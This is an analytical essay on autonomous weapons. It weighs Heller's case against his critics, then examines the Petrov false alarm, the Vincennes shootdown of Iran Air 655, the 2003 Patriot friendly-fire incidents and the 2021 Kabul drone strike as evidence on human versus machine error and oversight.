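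Heller doubts that training can do much about bias. He cites an experiment in which naval officers judged, in six 18-minute scenarios, how threatening approaching aircraft were. They paid too little attention to how reliable their sources were and remembered more of the information that supported their conclusions. Experienced officers were as biased as trainees. But the police study suggests that training can help, and soldiers in Iraq reported less mistreatment of civilians after ethics training. How much training helps probably depends on the type of mistake, and Heller's conclusion that human judgment is almost impossible to improve in combat is stronger than the evidence supports.

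### Compassion and the girl with the goats

In its 2015 report *Mind the Gap*, Human Rights Watch called compassion "a key safeguard against the killing of civilians". Machines lack compassion, even if they also lack anger.

Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger, gives an example in *Army of None* (2018). In 2004 he was with a sniper team in the mountains near Afghanistan's border with Pakistan when a girl of about five or six walked slowly around their position with some goats. The soldiers heard what they later realised was a radio, and concluded that she was reporting on them. Taliban fighters arrived soon after she left. Scharre recalls that nobody on the team suggested shooting her.

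The law arguably allowed killing the girl. Civilians can lose their protection by identifying targets for one side, and Heller notes that children can lose it in the same way as adults. A machine that followed only the law might therefore have killed her, and her death would not have been counted as a violation. A commander could prevent this with an extra rule against firing at small children, which Scharre's team did not need, but somebody would have to think of the case before the weapon is launched.

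Heller thinks mercy matters much less than critics believe, though he does not deny that soldiers sometimes show it. A crew that drops bombs from 25,000 feet never sees the people below. Compassion also cannot prevent a mistake, because a soldier who takes a farmer for a fighter does not know there is a civilian to spare. Heller cites one estimate that misidentification caused 70 percent of civilian deaths in Afghanistan and Iraq, and another that puts the share in Afghanistan at 50 percent. People made most of those identifications, so the figures support his low opinion of human judgment, but they do not measure how many of the same people a machine would have identified correctly.

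Heller also points out that soldiers often kill civilians on purpose. In 2023 the Early Warning Project, which tracks mass killing, listed 20 places where armed groups or governments were deliberately killing more than 1,000 civilians a year. Soldiers can refuse to take part in a massacre, but Heller believes they obey far more often. A machine with a fixed rule against attacking anyone it classifies as a civilian would never follow an order to do so.

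That would help against a rogue soldier or a brutal local commander, but it would do little against a government that wants the massacre, which orders the weapons and can leave the rule out. Killing thousands of people by hand takes many soldiers, some of whom may desert, warn the victims or testify later. With autonomous weapons, a few loyal technicians might be enough. Even if most soldiers obey, as Heller argues, a few refusals can save some of the victims.

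Finally, Heller questions whether mercy towards enemy soldiers is good. At Anzio in Italy, during the Second World War, British soldiers spotted a German enjoying the spring weather, unaware that he was exposed. They scared him off instead of shooting him. Their sergeant said they should have killed him, because he would now tell his friends exactly where the British trenches were. Heller adds that nobody knows whom the man went on to kill. This is a fair objection to counting every spared life as a life saved, but it applies less well to Scharre's case, because the girl had probably already reported the team's position and killing her might have gained the soldiers very little.

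### Being killed by a machine

Some critics would oppose autonomous weapons even if the weapons made fewer mistakes than people. Heyns later wrote that a machine "without morality or mortality" cannot do justice to the decision to use force, even if it is more accurate than a person. On this view, a machine violates its victim's dignity by treating the victim as an object to process. Human Rights Watch repeated the objection in *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025).

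Heller answers that an autonomous weapon carries out rules that people gave it and does not really decide anything. In his view, the person who chose the kind of target and launched the weapon has decided to kill. The International Committee of the Red Cross has replied to this kind of argument that such a person does not know exactly what the weapon will hit and so cannot intend each attack. Heller points to older ways of fighting that involve the same uncertainty. Since the early 1960s, helicopter crews have been able to drop the Mark 46 torpedo after a sonar contact and let it hunt for any submarine within range. Infantry also fire into areas where they only suspect that an enemy is hiding.

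He makes a similar point about dignity. The crew of a high-flying bomber knows no more about the people it kills than the officer who launches an autonomous weapon, and the victims of a shell cannot tell whether a person or a program aimed it. Some might even prefer to be killed by a machine, because it would not act out of hatred and might kill more quickly.

Schwarz and Renic object to these comparisons because a homing torpedo looks for one narrow kind of object, while the weapons that worry them would use artificial intelligence to pick targets by a much broader set of features. They also argue that a soldier who fires at a hillside without seeing anyone still understands what it means to kill a human being. But the officer who launches an autonomous weapon understands this too. Unless the soldier's understanding makes him hold fire more often or aim more carefully, it is hard to see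 how it protects the people on the hillside.

Heller's examples work best against people who accept bombers but reject autonomous weapons as impersonal. They do not answer someone who condemns both. Heller says that nobody can rebut such an objection, because it rests on premises that one either accepts or rejects. He can only point to the civilian deaths that upholding it might allow. He quotes three philosophers who are otherwise critical of autonomous weapons but concede that cutting civilian deaths in a war from 10,000 to 1,000 might well outweigh their moral objection.

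### Who answers for a wrongful attack

Human Rights Watch also argued in *Mind the Gap* that autonomous weapons would leave nobody to punish for some war crimes. Courts cannot punish a machine, and the programmer, the commander, the officer who launched the weapon, the lawyers who reviewed it and the company that built it might all blame one another.

Heller thinks the danger is real but overstated. Someone who uses an autonomous weapon to murder civilians is as guilty as someone who uses a rifle, and the weapon's software will probably contain a trace of the order. Someone who launches the weapon knowing that it will almost certainly commit a war crime is also guilty. Under customary law, recklessness (launching the weapon despite knowing that it might commit a war crime) is sometimes enough, though the statute of the International Criminal Court requires intent and knowledge for most purposes.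 Heller accepts that it would be harder to prove what a person knew when the weapon's behaviour is hard to predict.

Heller argues that this accountability gap should be compared with the one that already exists. No court would convict a careful pilot who reasonably mistook a wedding convoy for a column of fighters, so a properly tested weapon that made the same mistake would not create a new gap. The two cases differ when someone was careless. Investigators can ask a pilot why he did not look at the video again, but with an autonomous weapon the carelessness may lie in a choice of training pictures made years earlier by dozens of people, perhaps none of whom knew enough to be guilty of anything.

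Responsibility affects the number of deaths mainly because the threat of punishment makes people more careful. The threat cannot deter a machine, so it has to apply to the people who build, buy and launch the weapons. A weapon that stores its video and the reasons for each attack might help by leaving better evidence than a frightened crew's memories, provided the armed force keeps the records and lets outsiders see them.

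### Wars that start more easily

Heller says the most persuasive objection to autonomous weapons is that they weaken democratic governments' restraint about going to war. These governments hesitate partly because their own soldiers will die, which is less of a concern if machines do the fighting. Heller says critics have even understated this objection. Governments also hesitate because they expect to kill foreign civilians, so a weapon that spared civilians would remove a second reason for restraint.

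This could cancel the benefit he hopes for. Ten wars that each killed 1,000 civilians would kill 10,000 in total. If autonomous weapons reduced the toll to 700 per war but led governments to fight 15 wars instead of ten, the total would rise to 10,500. More generally, if the weapons cut civilian deaths per war by a share *c* and raise the number of wars by a share *w*, fewer civilians die overall only when (1 − *c*)(1 + *w*) is less than 1. With a 30 percent cut, the benefit disappears once there are about 43 percent more wars of the same kind.

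Nobody knows the value of *w*. It could even be negative if weak states used cheap autonomous weapons to deter invaders. Heller himself replies that most weapons of the past century also made war less risky for those who had them, so the objection is really to modern warfare in general.

The objection also does not support human control in particular. A pilot who flies an armed drone from another continent approves every attack, but is in no more danger than an officer who launches an autonomous weapon. Anyone who fears that countries will go to war more often when their own soldiers are safe has as much reason to restrict those drones. Requiring a person to approve each attack would meet the campaigners' main demand but would not solve this problem.

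### The exchange of 2025

In 2025 the *Harvard National Security Journal* published replies to Heller by Schwarz and Renic and by the lawyer Marta Bo, followed by his response. Schwarz and Renic accept that soldiers are deeply flawed, and say they know of no criticism of autonomous weapons that depends on thinking otherwise. They object that Heller compares real soldiers with the machines that developers imagine. Real systems learn from limited and sometimes unsuitable data, and may fail when conditions differ slightly from those in training. Bad weather or an unusual camera angle can confuse software designed to recognise what people are doing.

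Heller, in *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, agrees that nobody should trust the sellers' promises. But he points out that soldiers also go into battles that their training did not prepare them for. A machine can be trained in far more simulated situations because it does not need food, sleep or time with family, and its trainers do not have to reproduce the fear of death. This advantage is limited, because even a million simulated markets will not prepare a weapon for a funeral procession if nobody thought to simulate one. Every copy of the weapon will then make the same mistake.

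Bo, as quoted by Heller, says that software's errors are difficult to compare with people's when statistics on people's targeting errors are lacking. She also warns that people pass on their biases when they label the data from which software learns. Heller answers with the laboratory studies and with data on marksmanship. In a US Army simulation with 2,000 soldiers, a quarter hit fewer than 23 of 40 targets, and a bullet that misses a fighter can hit a bystander. Poor marksmanship is a good argument for guided weapons, but not for letting them choose the target.

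In his response, Heller also writes that machines may outperform people in the air and at sea in the near future, but that in close fighting in dense cities this could take decades or never happen. Most of his evidence about people fits this prediction poorly. The shooting experiments involve strangers holding ambiguous objects at close range, a situation he now thinks machines may never handle better than soldiers. A cadet's mistake about a man with a drill is weak evidence about who should decide to fire at a warship. Of the studies discussed here, the one on naval officers and aircraft is closest to the combat in which he expects machines to succeed first.

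Schwarz and Renic also dispute the idea that emotion is what makes war cruel. They draw on history to warn that giving up human agency to systematic and anonymous processes of violence leads to "battlefield misconduct or worse". They had made this argument at length in a 2023 article, *Crimes of Dispassion*. In their view, a calm, efficient killing process is dangerous because nobody in it feels the weight of any single death. They cite a report on an American targeting system whose users could approve as many as 80 targets in an hour, or one every 45 seconds.

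Heller objects that the advocates he is answering never explain why machines with no idea of the value of life would make war more violent. Commanders might order more attacks, and accept weaker evidence for each, if an attack takes little effort, or fewer people might be in a position to object. Both explanations are plausible, but history does not clearly favour human control. People carried out every stage of the Holocaust, the best-known case of systematic killing, and their presence did not prevent it. Having a person in the process is therefore no safeguard unless that person has meaningful control.

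Bo also objects to the choice that Heller offers. She says most armed forces are combining people with machines, so the useful question is how a given combination works. Heller replies that software which proposes targets might help people spare civilians or might lead them to kill more, and that only evidence can show which. He cites Israel's Lavender system as a cause for concern. He also worries about people overruling a machine when it is right, and concludes that people belong in the loop only when the weapons can't be trusted.

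A person can prevent some harm even when the machine makes fewer mistakes than people do, for example by stopping an attack on boys who are obviously playing. Heller would have people do their checking earlier, by certifying the weapon before it goes into battle, but they cannot see at that stage who will be in the line of fire during a particular attack.

### Which disputes evidence could settle

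Heller says that his view is a prediction that could turn out to be wrong, whereas his critics assume that people are better. This is partly fair, because Schwarz and Renic call machines permanently unfit for the decision to kill, a view that no test result could change. But Heller's prediction is also hard to refute, because he says only that machines will do better "one day". If machines still did worse in 2050, he could say that they needed more time. To be testable, his claim needs to specify a date, a kind of combat and an error rate.

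Researchers could test the argument about intentions by filming actors in hundreds of scenes like the one with the toy guns, some dangerous and some harmless. They could show the scenes to rested soldiers, exhausted soldiers, a program, and soldiers working with the program. The results would show how often each one mistook a harmless scene for a dangerous one, and whether soldiers and software fail on the same scenes. Measuring rare mistakes would require very large tests. Even if a weapon made no mistake in 3,000 independent trials, statisticians could only be about 95 percent confident that its true error rate was below one in 1,000. An enemy who studies the weapon will also look for scenes that the testers left out.

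Evidence could partly settle the dispute about responsibility, since investigators can count how many wrongful attacks of each kind lead to a trial or a change in practice. The effect on the number of wars is much harder to measure. There are few wars to compare, and governments rarely admit that they started one because they expected to lose little. Historians could still study whether states that acquired armed drones used force more often afterwards, although states may buy drones because they already expect to fight.

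No test can show whether being killed by a machine is an indignity. The tests researchers can run also depend on a moral choice about what to count. If researchers included a scene like the one Scharre describes, they would have to decide beforehand whether a weapon that shot the girl had passed or failed. A lawyer might mark the shot as correct, but everyone on Scharre's team behaved as if it would have been wrong.

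## Three mistaken warnings of attack

Heller expects machines to outperform people first in the air and at sea. Crews there have worked with automated warning and defence systems for decades, and some of the mistakes are unusually well documented. In 1983 a Soviet satellite system raised a false alarm, and the officer on duty rejected it. In 1988 an American crew shot down an airliner although their ship's recordings showed it climbing normally. In 2003 the software of American missile batteries classed friendly aircraft as incoming missiles, and the operators did not correct the error.

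### Stanislav Petrov and the five missiles

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in command of a bunker south of Moscow that monitored the Soviet Union's early-warning satellites. Relations with the West were tense. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) notes that the United States was openly planning to deploy new missiles in Europe, and that Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner three weeks earlier.

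The satellite system, Oko, reported that the United States had launched a ballistic missile, and then four more. An American missile would have taken roughly half an hour to arrive, and the Soviet leadership needed much of that time to decide on a response, so Petrov had only minutes. He reported a false alarm, though he was not certain it was one. No missiles came, and by the usual account, the satellites had mistaken sunlight for the flames of rocket engines.

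According to Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm*, Petrov later said that his main reason was the number of missiles. He expected a real American attack to begin with a barrage large enough to cripple the Soviet Union, and five missiles could not do that. Suppose, using invented figures, that only one real attack in 100 would begin with so few missiles, but that half of all false alarms would show so few. Seeing five missiles would then raise the odds of a false alarm 50-fold.

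Petrov also distrusted the satellites. Ground radar showed nothing unusual, but this meant little at first, because radar could not have detected any missiles until some minutes after the satellites did. Once missiles should have been within its range, the lack of radar detections became strong evidence against an attack.

He was better placed than most officers to doubt the alarm. Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018) describes him as a software engineer who spent most of his time fine-tuning Oko's programs and also worked regular 12-hour shifts in the bunker. The Soviet armed forces had put Oko into service in late 1982, before it was fully ready. An officer who knew only the alarm procedure might have had no reason to doubt the warning.

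Petrov could not launch anything. His job was to report warnings up the chain of command, and the top leadership would have decided whether to retaliate. Pavel Podvig, who runs the research project Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2022), thinks Petrov did the right thing but doubts that he prevented a strike single-handedly. Bruce Blair, an American specialist in nuclear strategy, believed that Soviet leaders would have retaliated if told that an attack was under way and given a couple of minutes to decide. Neither view can be tested. The incident is good evidence that a person can recognise a machine's false alarm under pressure, but much weaker evidence that Petrov's judgment prevented a nuclear war.

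### Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz. According to ADST's *USS Vincennes Shoots Down Iran Air Flight 655* (2014), the ship was pursuing them in Iranian territorial waters. It carried Aegis, a combat system that links radar, computers and missiles. Aegis can fire by itself in one mode, but that day a person was in the loop: Captain Will Rogers decided to fire and turned the firing key.

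The crew had reasons to expect an air attack. An Iraqi jet had hit another American warship, the USS Stark, a year earlier. Iran had recently moved F-14 fighters to Bandar Abbas, an airport that military and civilian aircraft shared. American intelligence had also warned of an unusual attack around the Fourth of July. Standing instructions told crews to label every aircraft that took off from Iran "unknown assumed enemy".

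Iran Air Flight 655 left Bandar Abbas for Dubai 27 minutes late, while the Vincennes was firing at the gunboats. Rear Admiral William Fogarty's team reconstructed the next seven minutes from the ship's tapes and the crew's testimony, in the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988). Distances are in nautical miles.

| Local time | The aircraft in the ship's recordings | What the crew did |
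|---|---|---|
| 10:17 | 47 miles away, at 900 feet | Detected it by radar |
| 10:20 | About 40 miles away, climbing | Announced that it was an F-14; a gun jammed and the ship turned sharply |
| 10:21 | 28 miles away, climbing | Told headquarters that they would fire at 20 miles unless it turned away |
| 10:22 | 20 miles away, at about 10,000 feet and climbing | Continued the warnings; Rogers decided not to fire yet |
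| 10:23:45 | About 15 miles away, above 11,000 feet and climbing | Began to report that it was descending |
| 10:24:05 | Just under 12 miles away, above 12,000 feet and climbing | Rogers turned the firing key |
| 10:24:43 | 8 miles away, at 13,500 feet | The first of two missiles hit |

All 290 people on board died. Rogers had known about the aircraft for about three minutes and 40 seconds when he decided to fire, and he had spent much of that time dealing with the gunboats. One officer had stood up and told him the aircraft might be commercial, and Rogers had raised a hand to show he had heard.

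The F-14 label probably came from a misdirected radio query. Aircraft carry transponders that answer coded queries, a method called identification friend or foe (IFF). Military aircraft can answer in Mode II, but the airliner had only Mode III, which both military and civilian aircraft use. An operator on the Vincennes selected the airliner as it took off and left it selected for almost 90 seconds. His equipment did not automatically follow the aircraft, so it kept querying the area around the airport. Investigators thought that a military aircraft on the ground had probably answered, since the weather that day carried radio signals unusually far. The operator thought the answer came from the airliner and announced that it was an F-14.

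The aircraft's silence seemed to confirm that it was hostile. The Vincennes sent most of its warnings on a military distress frequency and the rest on the international one. The warnings gave a course and speed but did not make clear which aircraft the ship was calling. Fogarty concluded that the airliner's pilot was probably too busy with the climb and air traffic control to listen to the distress frequency. An airliner could easily have failed to answer, so the crew should have treated the silence as only weak evidence of hostility.

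In the last 20 to 30 seconds before Rogers decided to fire, a petty officer repeatedly reported over the ship's internal circuit that the aircraft was descending, although his own display should have shown it climbing. Rogers's main adviser on air defence passed the reports on without checking the altitude on the console in front of him. The adviser told the inquiry that "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people" he knew to be reliable. Rogers could not see the mistake on the large screen he was using, because it did not show altitude in real time.

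### What scenario fulfillment explains

The tapes and the testimony differed so much that Fogarty asked the Navy for a psychiatrist and a physiologist. The two experts suggested that the petty officer had experienced "scenario fulfillment", a confirmation bias under stress that can make people perceive things that did not happen. Arkin hopes machines can avoid this bias. The petty officer expected an Iranian attack, and the Mode II signal seemed to show that it had begun. An attacking fighter would descend towards the ship, so he may have unconsciously perceived the aircraft's climb as a descent.

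Scenario fulfillment fits the evidence, but the US Department of Defense inquiry also offered simpler explanations. The petty officer may have called out only the distance, which was falling, and others may have mistaken it for altitude. Or he may have misread his display and swapped the two numbers. The crew's memories also included later events. Several sailors remembered an altitude of 7,800 feet, and investigators matched one of these memories to the height of the falling wreckage 33 seconds after the missile hit. The medical experts arrived after the hearings had closed, so scenario fulfillment was their interpretation, and nobody had measured it.

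Senior officers disagreed about whether the false reports of a descent had changed the outcome. Fogarty wrote that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the data in Aegis. General George Crist, the head of US Central Command, thought the final report of a rapid descent might have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought this unlikely. In his view, Rogers would still have faced an unidentified aircraft that had taken off from a military airfield, was flying straight at him during a battle and did not answer.

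The captain of a nearby frigate, the USS Sides, saw the same aircraft at 11,000 feet and decided that it was no threat. He considered its route, the absence of military radar signals, the limited ability of F-14s to attack ships and how earlier flights had behaved. Two of his crew had identified it as a civilian flight. However, it was not flying directly at the Sides, so he had less to fear from being wrong.

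The inquiry found no negligence or culpable conduct by American naval personnel and said that Iran shared responsibility because it had let an airliner fly low towards a battle. Fogarty recommended a study of stress in the crews of modern warships, better IFF training and an option to show altitude on the large screen. He also asked the Navy to find a way to make the IFF query follow the selected aircraft. Crowe added that the screen should show whether an aircraft was ascending or descending.

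The favourable verdict on the crew deserves some caution because the armed forces were judging their own officers. But the inquiry also corrected Crowe's public account. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*, Crowe had at first said that the aircraft was diving and outside its normal air corridor. Fogarty found that it was climbing and inside the corridor.

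### The Patriot shootdowns

Patriot is a ground-based system that the US Army uses against missiles and aircraft. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, its main task was to stop ballistic missiles. Its crews had no general air-defence role, but they could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar signals.

On 23 March a Patriot battery in northern Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning from a mission. Both men on board, Kevin Main and David Williams, died. The battery's crew had about 60 seconds to decide whether the dot on the screen was a friendly bomber or an Iraqi missile, according to *Tornado crew shot down after friend or foe system failed* (The Times, 2004). Ten days later another Patriot unit shot down a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

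The software had classed one aircraft as an anti-radiation missile and the other as a ballistic missile. Patriot identifies an object by its speed, position, electronic emissions and response to an IFF query, then displays the classification as an icon. The Tornado was flying fast and descending, so its path may have resembled that of a missile aimed at the radar. Aerospace Daily & Defense Report noted that US Central Command also blamed the aircraft's faulty IFF transponder. If the transponder did not respond, the operators had one less way to discover the error. The icon showed them the computer's classification but not how uncertain it was.

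Central Command's investigators found that the crew had fired in what it believed was self-defence and had followed the existing procedures and rules. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee of outside advisers to the Secretary of Defense, found that Patriot's operating protocol was largely automatic and that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. This suited a war with heavy missile attacks, in which a slow response could be fatal. In Iraq, however, Patriot crews engaged nine ballistic missiles in 30 days, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties.

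With so many friendly aircraft in the sky, even a very reliable classifier could make fatal mistakes. Patriot crews shot down two friendly aircraft over 41,000 sorties, or about one in every 20,500. But if those two aircraft and the nine missiles were the crews' only targets, nearly one in five targets was friendly. An operator deciding how much to trust a "missile" icon needs this second figure, because the first measures a pilot's risk on a single flight.

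The board judged Patriot's performance against Iraqi missiles a substantial success. It counted eight of the nine engagements as successful and the ninth as probably successful, and none of the missiles killed anyone or caused damage. The automatic protocol may therefore have saved lives, but nobody knows how many of these missiles a more cautious crew would also have stopped.

The board also found that the military IFF system had performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had properly fixed it. It found that the batteries were poorly connected to other radars and command posts, and that some had weak links even to their own battalion headquarters. An operator who doubted an icon might therefore have had nobody to ask.

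To prevent further shootdowns, the board recommended repairing the IFF system, setting up safe corridors for returning aircraft and sharing more information between air-defence systems. It also called for changes to software, displays and training to give operators more oversight and control of major actions. A change of mode alone would have left the operators' icons and training unchanged.

Philip Coyle, a former head of weapons testing at the Pentagon, questioned why the batteries were firing at aircraft at all. In the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing*, he pointed out that the coalition controlled the sky, so almost any aircraft there was American or British. If Patriot could not distinguish aircraft from missiles, he said, it needed much stricter rules of engagement.

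### Patriot and Aegis under different doctrines

*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a report for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, compares how the US Army used Patriot with how the US Navy used Aegis. Both systems can leave more or less of the work to the operator.

| Setting | Who identifies the target | Who decides to fire |
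|---|---|---|
| Manual identification | The operator | The operator |
| Automatic identification | The software | The operator |
| Semi-automatic engagement | The software, which also picks out threats | The operator |
| Automatic engagement | The software | The software, unless the operator stops it |

The operator is in the loop in the first three settings and on the loop in the last. But the difference between the two roles depends on what the operator does before pressing a button. In 2002, Army guidance made automatic engagement the default for Patriot. Critics said the Army's training relied on rote drills and gave operators too little practice in judgment. Kahn and colleagues write that in some of the 2003 incidents the system was only in semi-automatic mode, and a person confirmed the attack on a wrongly identified aircraft. They quote a researcher who argued that a semi-automatic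 system with poorly trained staff is in practice fully automatic.

Patriot's reputation from the 1991 Gulf War also encouraged trust, but it left out an important failure. *Machine Failing* (2024), an article in the Texas National Security Review, describes how Patriot's tracking lost precision after its computer ran continuously for a long time. Specialists knew about the fault and had written a correction, but they gave it low priority because they did not expect crews to leave the computer on for so long. Operators who had heard mainly about Patriot's successes had little chance to learn when to doubt it.

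The Navy gave people more of the work, with several qualified sailors helping to identify an aircraft even when Aegis could do so automatically. Training material warned that equipment could fail, and supervisors were supposed to question Aegis's data and combine it with other reports. On the Vincennes, however, the extra people repeated one another's mistake. The petty officer convinced the adviser, who convinced the captain, and none of them read the altitude independently.

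Kahn and colleagues present the Vincennes as a case of bias against automation, because the crew did not use correct information from Aegis. This is only partly right. They write that Aegis identified the aircraft as civilian, but Crowe stated that the system could not identify an aircraft's type and that people had to make that judgment. Aegis did record a civilian-compatible IFF code and a steady climb. The first mistake looks more like automation bias, since an operator accepted a Mode II reading without checking its source. The crew then trusted their colleagues over the altitude display.

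Distrusting a machine also does not necessarily make people slower to fire. A 1991 Navy training manual, written three years after the shootdown, warned that IFF equipment might be faulty. But it told sailors that if time was short and no correct answer came, "we must assume that the contact is an enemy". A crew following this advice could distrust the equipment and still shoot down an airliner or a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder.

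The comparison shows that a supervisor's work under the same setting can differ depending on training and orders. It cannot show which doctrine kills fewer people. Patriot was mainly defending troops and bases against ballistic missiles, whereas the Vincennes was a ship under attack near a civilian airport. There were only a few accidents, 15 years apart, and nobody has published how many aircraft each service correctly left alone.

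*Hands on the Trigger* (2026), an advocacy report from Americans for Responsible Innovation, places more weight on design, arguing that the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed once a system reaches the field. Both accidents partly support this. A sailor could not quickly redesign a screen that hid altitude, and a Patriot operator could not build a missing data link during an attack. But commanders could have changed the rules for firing, and the Army could have taught its operators to expect false alarms.

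### Would another division of work have helped?

| Incident | The machine | The people | Time to decide | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Petrov, 1983 | Wrong: reported five missiles | Right: judged the alarm false | Minutes | 0 |
| Vincennes, 1988 | Mostly right: recorded a climb, but its IFF equipment misled an operator | Wrong: saw a descending fighter | About 3 minutes 40 seconds | 290 |
| Patriot, 2003 | Wrong: classed two aircraft as missiles | Wrong: did not correct it | About 60 seconds for the Tornado | 3 |

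A fully automatic system that launched nuclear missiles on a satellite warning alone would have launched them after the 1983 alarm. A program that waited for ground radar to confirm the warning, or one that ignored very small attacks, would not have launched. Software could have followed some of Petrov's reasoning, but only if its designers had thought of it in advance. Petrov could use what he knew about American strategy and Oko's faults without anyone having written a rule for that night. Closer human control would have added little, since his superiors already had to decide whether to retaliate.

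For the Vincennes, the effect of full autonomy would have depended on the rule the crew gave Aegis. Under a rule to fire at any aircraft from Iran that came within 20 miles and did not answer, Aegis would have killed the passengers about two minutes earlier. Rogers had planned to fire at that distance but waited. If the rule had also required the recorded altitude to be falling, Aegis would not have fired at the airliner. But Crowe noted that the airliner was low enough to attack the ship even at its true altitude, so Aegis might also have spared a real attacker under that rule. Iranian fighters had flown without IFF signals during a battle that April, so Aegis could also have missed an attacker under a rule that required a military signal.

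Requiring another person's approval did not help in 1988. Rogers asked his regional headquarters for permission to fire, and it agreed on condition that he warn the aircraft first. But headquarters had no usable live data link and relied on the crew's report of an approaching F-14. A better check would have been someone reading the recorded altitude aloud before Rogers turned the key, or a program, much like the ethical governor that Arkin proposed, warning him that the supposed attacker was climbing in a civilian air corridor. Either might have saved everyone on board if Fogarty was right that Rogers might have held his fire. If Crowe was right, Rogers would probably have fired anyway, and only a clear identification of the aircraft or an earlier decision to keep the ship away from the airliner's route would have saved them.

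Full autonomy would not have saved the three airmen in 2003, because the software had already misclassified their aircraft. Asking operators with the same training to approve the same icons would probably not have saved them either. A temporary ban on firing at anything except ballistic missiles could have protected the aircraft that Patriot classed as an anti-radiation missile. The ban would have exposed the battery to real anti-radiation missiles, but the only attack on a Patriot battery that the Defense Science Board described came from an American pilot who mistook the battery for an Iraqi one.

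The ban would not have protected the other aircraft, because Patriot classed it as a ballistic missile. To save its crew, an operator would have needed a reason to doubt the icon, such as a track from another radar or a working IFF response, and permission to hold fire while checking. But if an operator had held fire for 30 seconds to check each of the nine real missiles, some of them might have reached the troops below.

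## Drones flown by people in Kabul and Kherson

The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute to question what their screen showed. In Kabul on 29 August 2021, an American team watched one car for eight hours and still killed ten civilians, seven of them children. Around the Ukrainian city of Kherson, Russian drone pilots have followed civilians on live video and deliberately attacked them. In both places, people chose the targets and decided when to attack.

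### Eight hours behind a white Corolla

Three days before the Kabul strike, ISIS-K, the Afghan branch of Islamic State, attacked the airport during the American evacuation, killing 13 American service members and more than 100 civilians. General Kenneth McKenzie, the commander of U.S. Central Command, said in a briefing that more than 60 reports of imminent threats arrived in the 36 hours before the strike (U.S. Central Command, 2021). Some conflicted. One recurring report was that ISIS-K would use a white Toyota Corolla.

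The Americans sent as many as six Reaper drones to watch a compound they associated with the group. At 8:52 a.m. a white Corolla stopped there, and the drones followed it when it left. The driver was Zemari Ahmadi, who worked for the aid organisation Nutrition and Education International.

Ahmadi spent the day driving around the city, picking up and dropping off other men. He stopped twice at the aid organisation's office. At 11:19, men unloaded bags and jugs from the car there. The car left three minutes later, at about the time the Americans received intelligence that an ISIS-K cell leader in Kabul was dropping off supplies. In the afternoon, men at the same office loaded the car with objects that the team took for explosives.

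At 4:51 Ahmadi backed into a compound about three kilometres from the airport, the closest he had come all day. A man walked up to the car, and the team took him for an accomplice. The team decided to fire while the car was stationary and set the missile to explode inside it, to reduce the danger to anyone nearby. The missile hit at 4:53.

The team had reported only two adults at the scene. According to the Center for Civilians in Conflict (CIVIC), the missile killed Ahmadi, three of his children aged 20, 16 and 10, a 30-year-old cousin, and five younger children aged two to seven.

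| What the team saw | What it believed | The likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| A white Corolla at a suspected ISIS-K compound | The car from the threat reports | A common model, driven by an aid worker |
| A man handing over a bag | Preparation for an attack like the one on 26 August | A laptop bag from Ahmadi's boss |
| Men loading containers into the car | Explosives | Water for Ahmadi's home |
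| A large fireball after the missile hit | A bomb in the car going off | A propane tank behind the car catching fire |

Just Security's *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike* explains the bag and the water, and McKenzie explained the propane tank. He maintained that the first compound was connected to ISIS-K, because someone fired rockets at the airport from there less than a day later. If so, the intelligence about the building was right, but the team wrongly assumed that a visitor must belong to the plot.

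McKenzie said the team had not rushed the strike. He also said it had no time to establish a "pattern of life", a record of how someone normally spends his days. These statements are compatible because the team could watch eight hours of video of Ahmadi on one day without learning his usual routine.

### What the inspector general found

The US defence secretary asked Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, to investigate. His full report is classified, but the Defense Department's one-page summary, *Investigation into 29 Aug CIVCAS in Afghanistan* (2021), states that he interviewed 29 people under oath, 22 of them directly involved. He found no violation of the law of war and no criminal negligence. Roll Call's *Pentagon investigator finds no crime in Kabul drone strike* (2021) quotes him blaming an "aggregate process breakdown" that involved many people.

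One part of this breakdown was confirmation bias. Everything Ahmadi did was consistent with both preparing a bomb and doing an ordinary day's work. Suppose, with invented figures, that the team gave the car a 20 percent chance of belonging to the plot when it left the first compound, and that a bomber had a 60 percent chance of loading containers into his car that day and an aid worker a 50 percent chance. Seeing the containers should then raise the team's estimate from 20 percent to about 23. Even four independent clues of that strength would raise it only to 34 percent. A team that asks only whether each clue fits a bomber can easily become far more certain.

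Communication was also poor. The support teams that operated the drones could use only secure text chat to explain what they saw to the strike cell, the group directing the attack, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. Marguiles (2025) notes in *Benchmarks for Reducing Civilian Harm in Armed Conflict* that Said also thought a lack of high-resolution video had contributed.

Said found evidence of a child at the compound in video from two minutes before the launch, about when the car arrived. He had studied the footage carefully and without pressure, and says in Coffee or Die's *‘Evidence of a Child’ Visible 2 Minutes Before Kabul Drone Strike* that he had weeks to review data the team had to judge in hours. Although someone could have seen the child in the footage, an ordinary crew might not have.

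He recommended a procedure to counter confirmation bias, better sharing of information, and a better check for civilians before a strike. For the first, he suggested a "red team" of one or more people in the strike cell whose job is to challenge its conclusions. He explains in Air Force Times' *Watchdog finds no misconduct in mistaken Afghan airstrike* that such a person would point out that the activity on the screen "could also be very benign".

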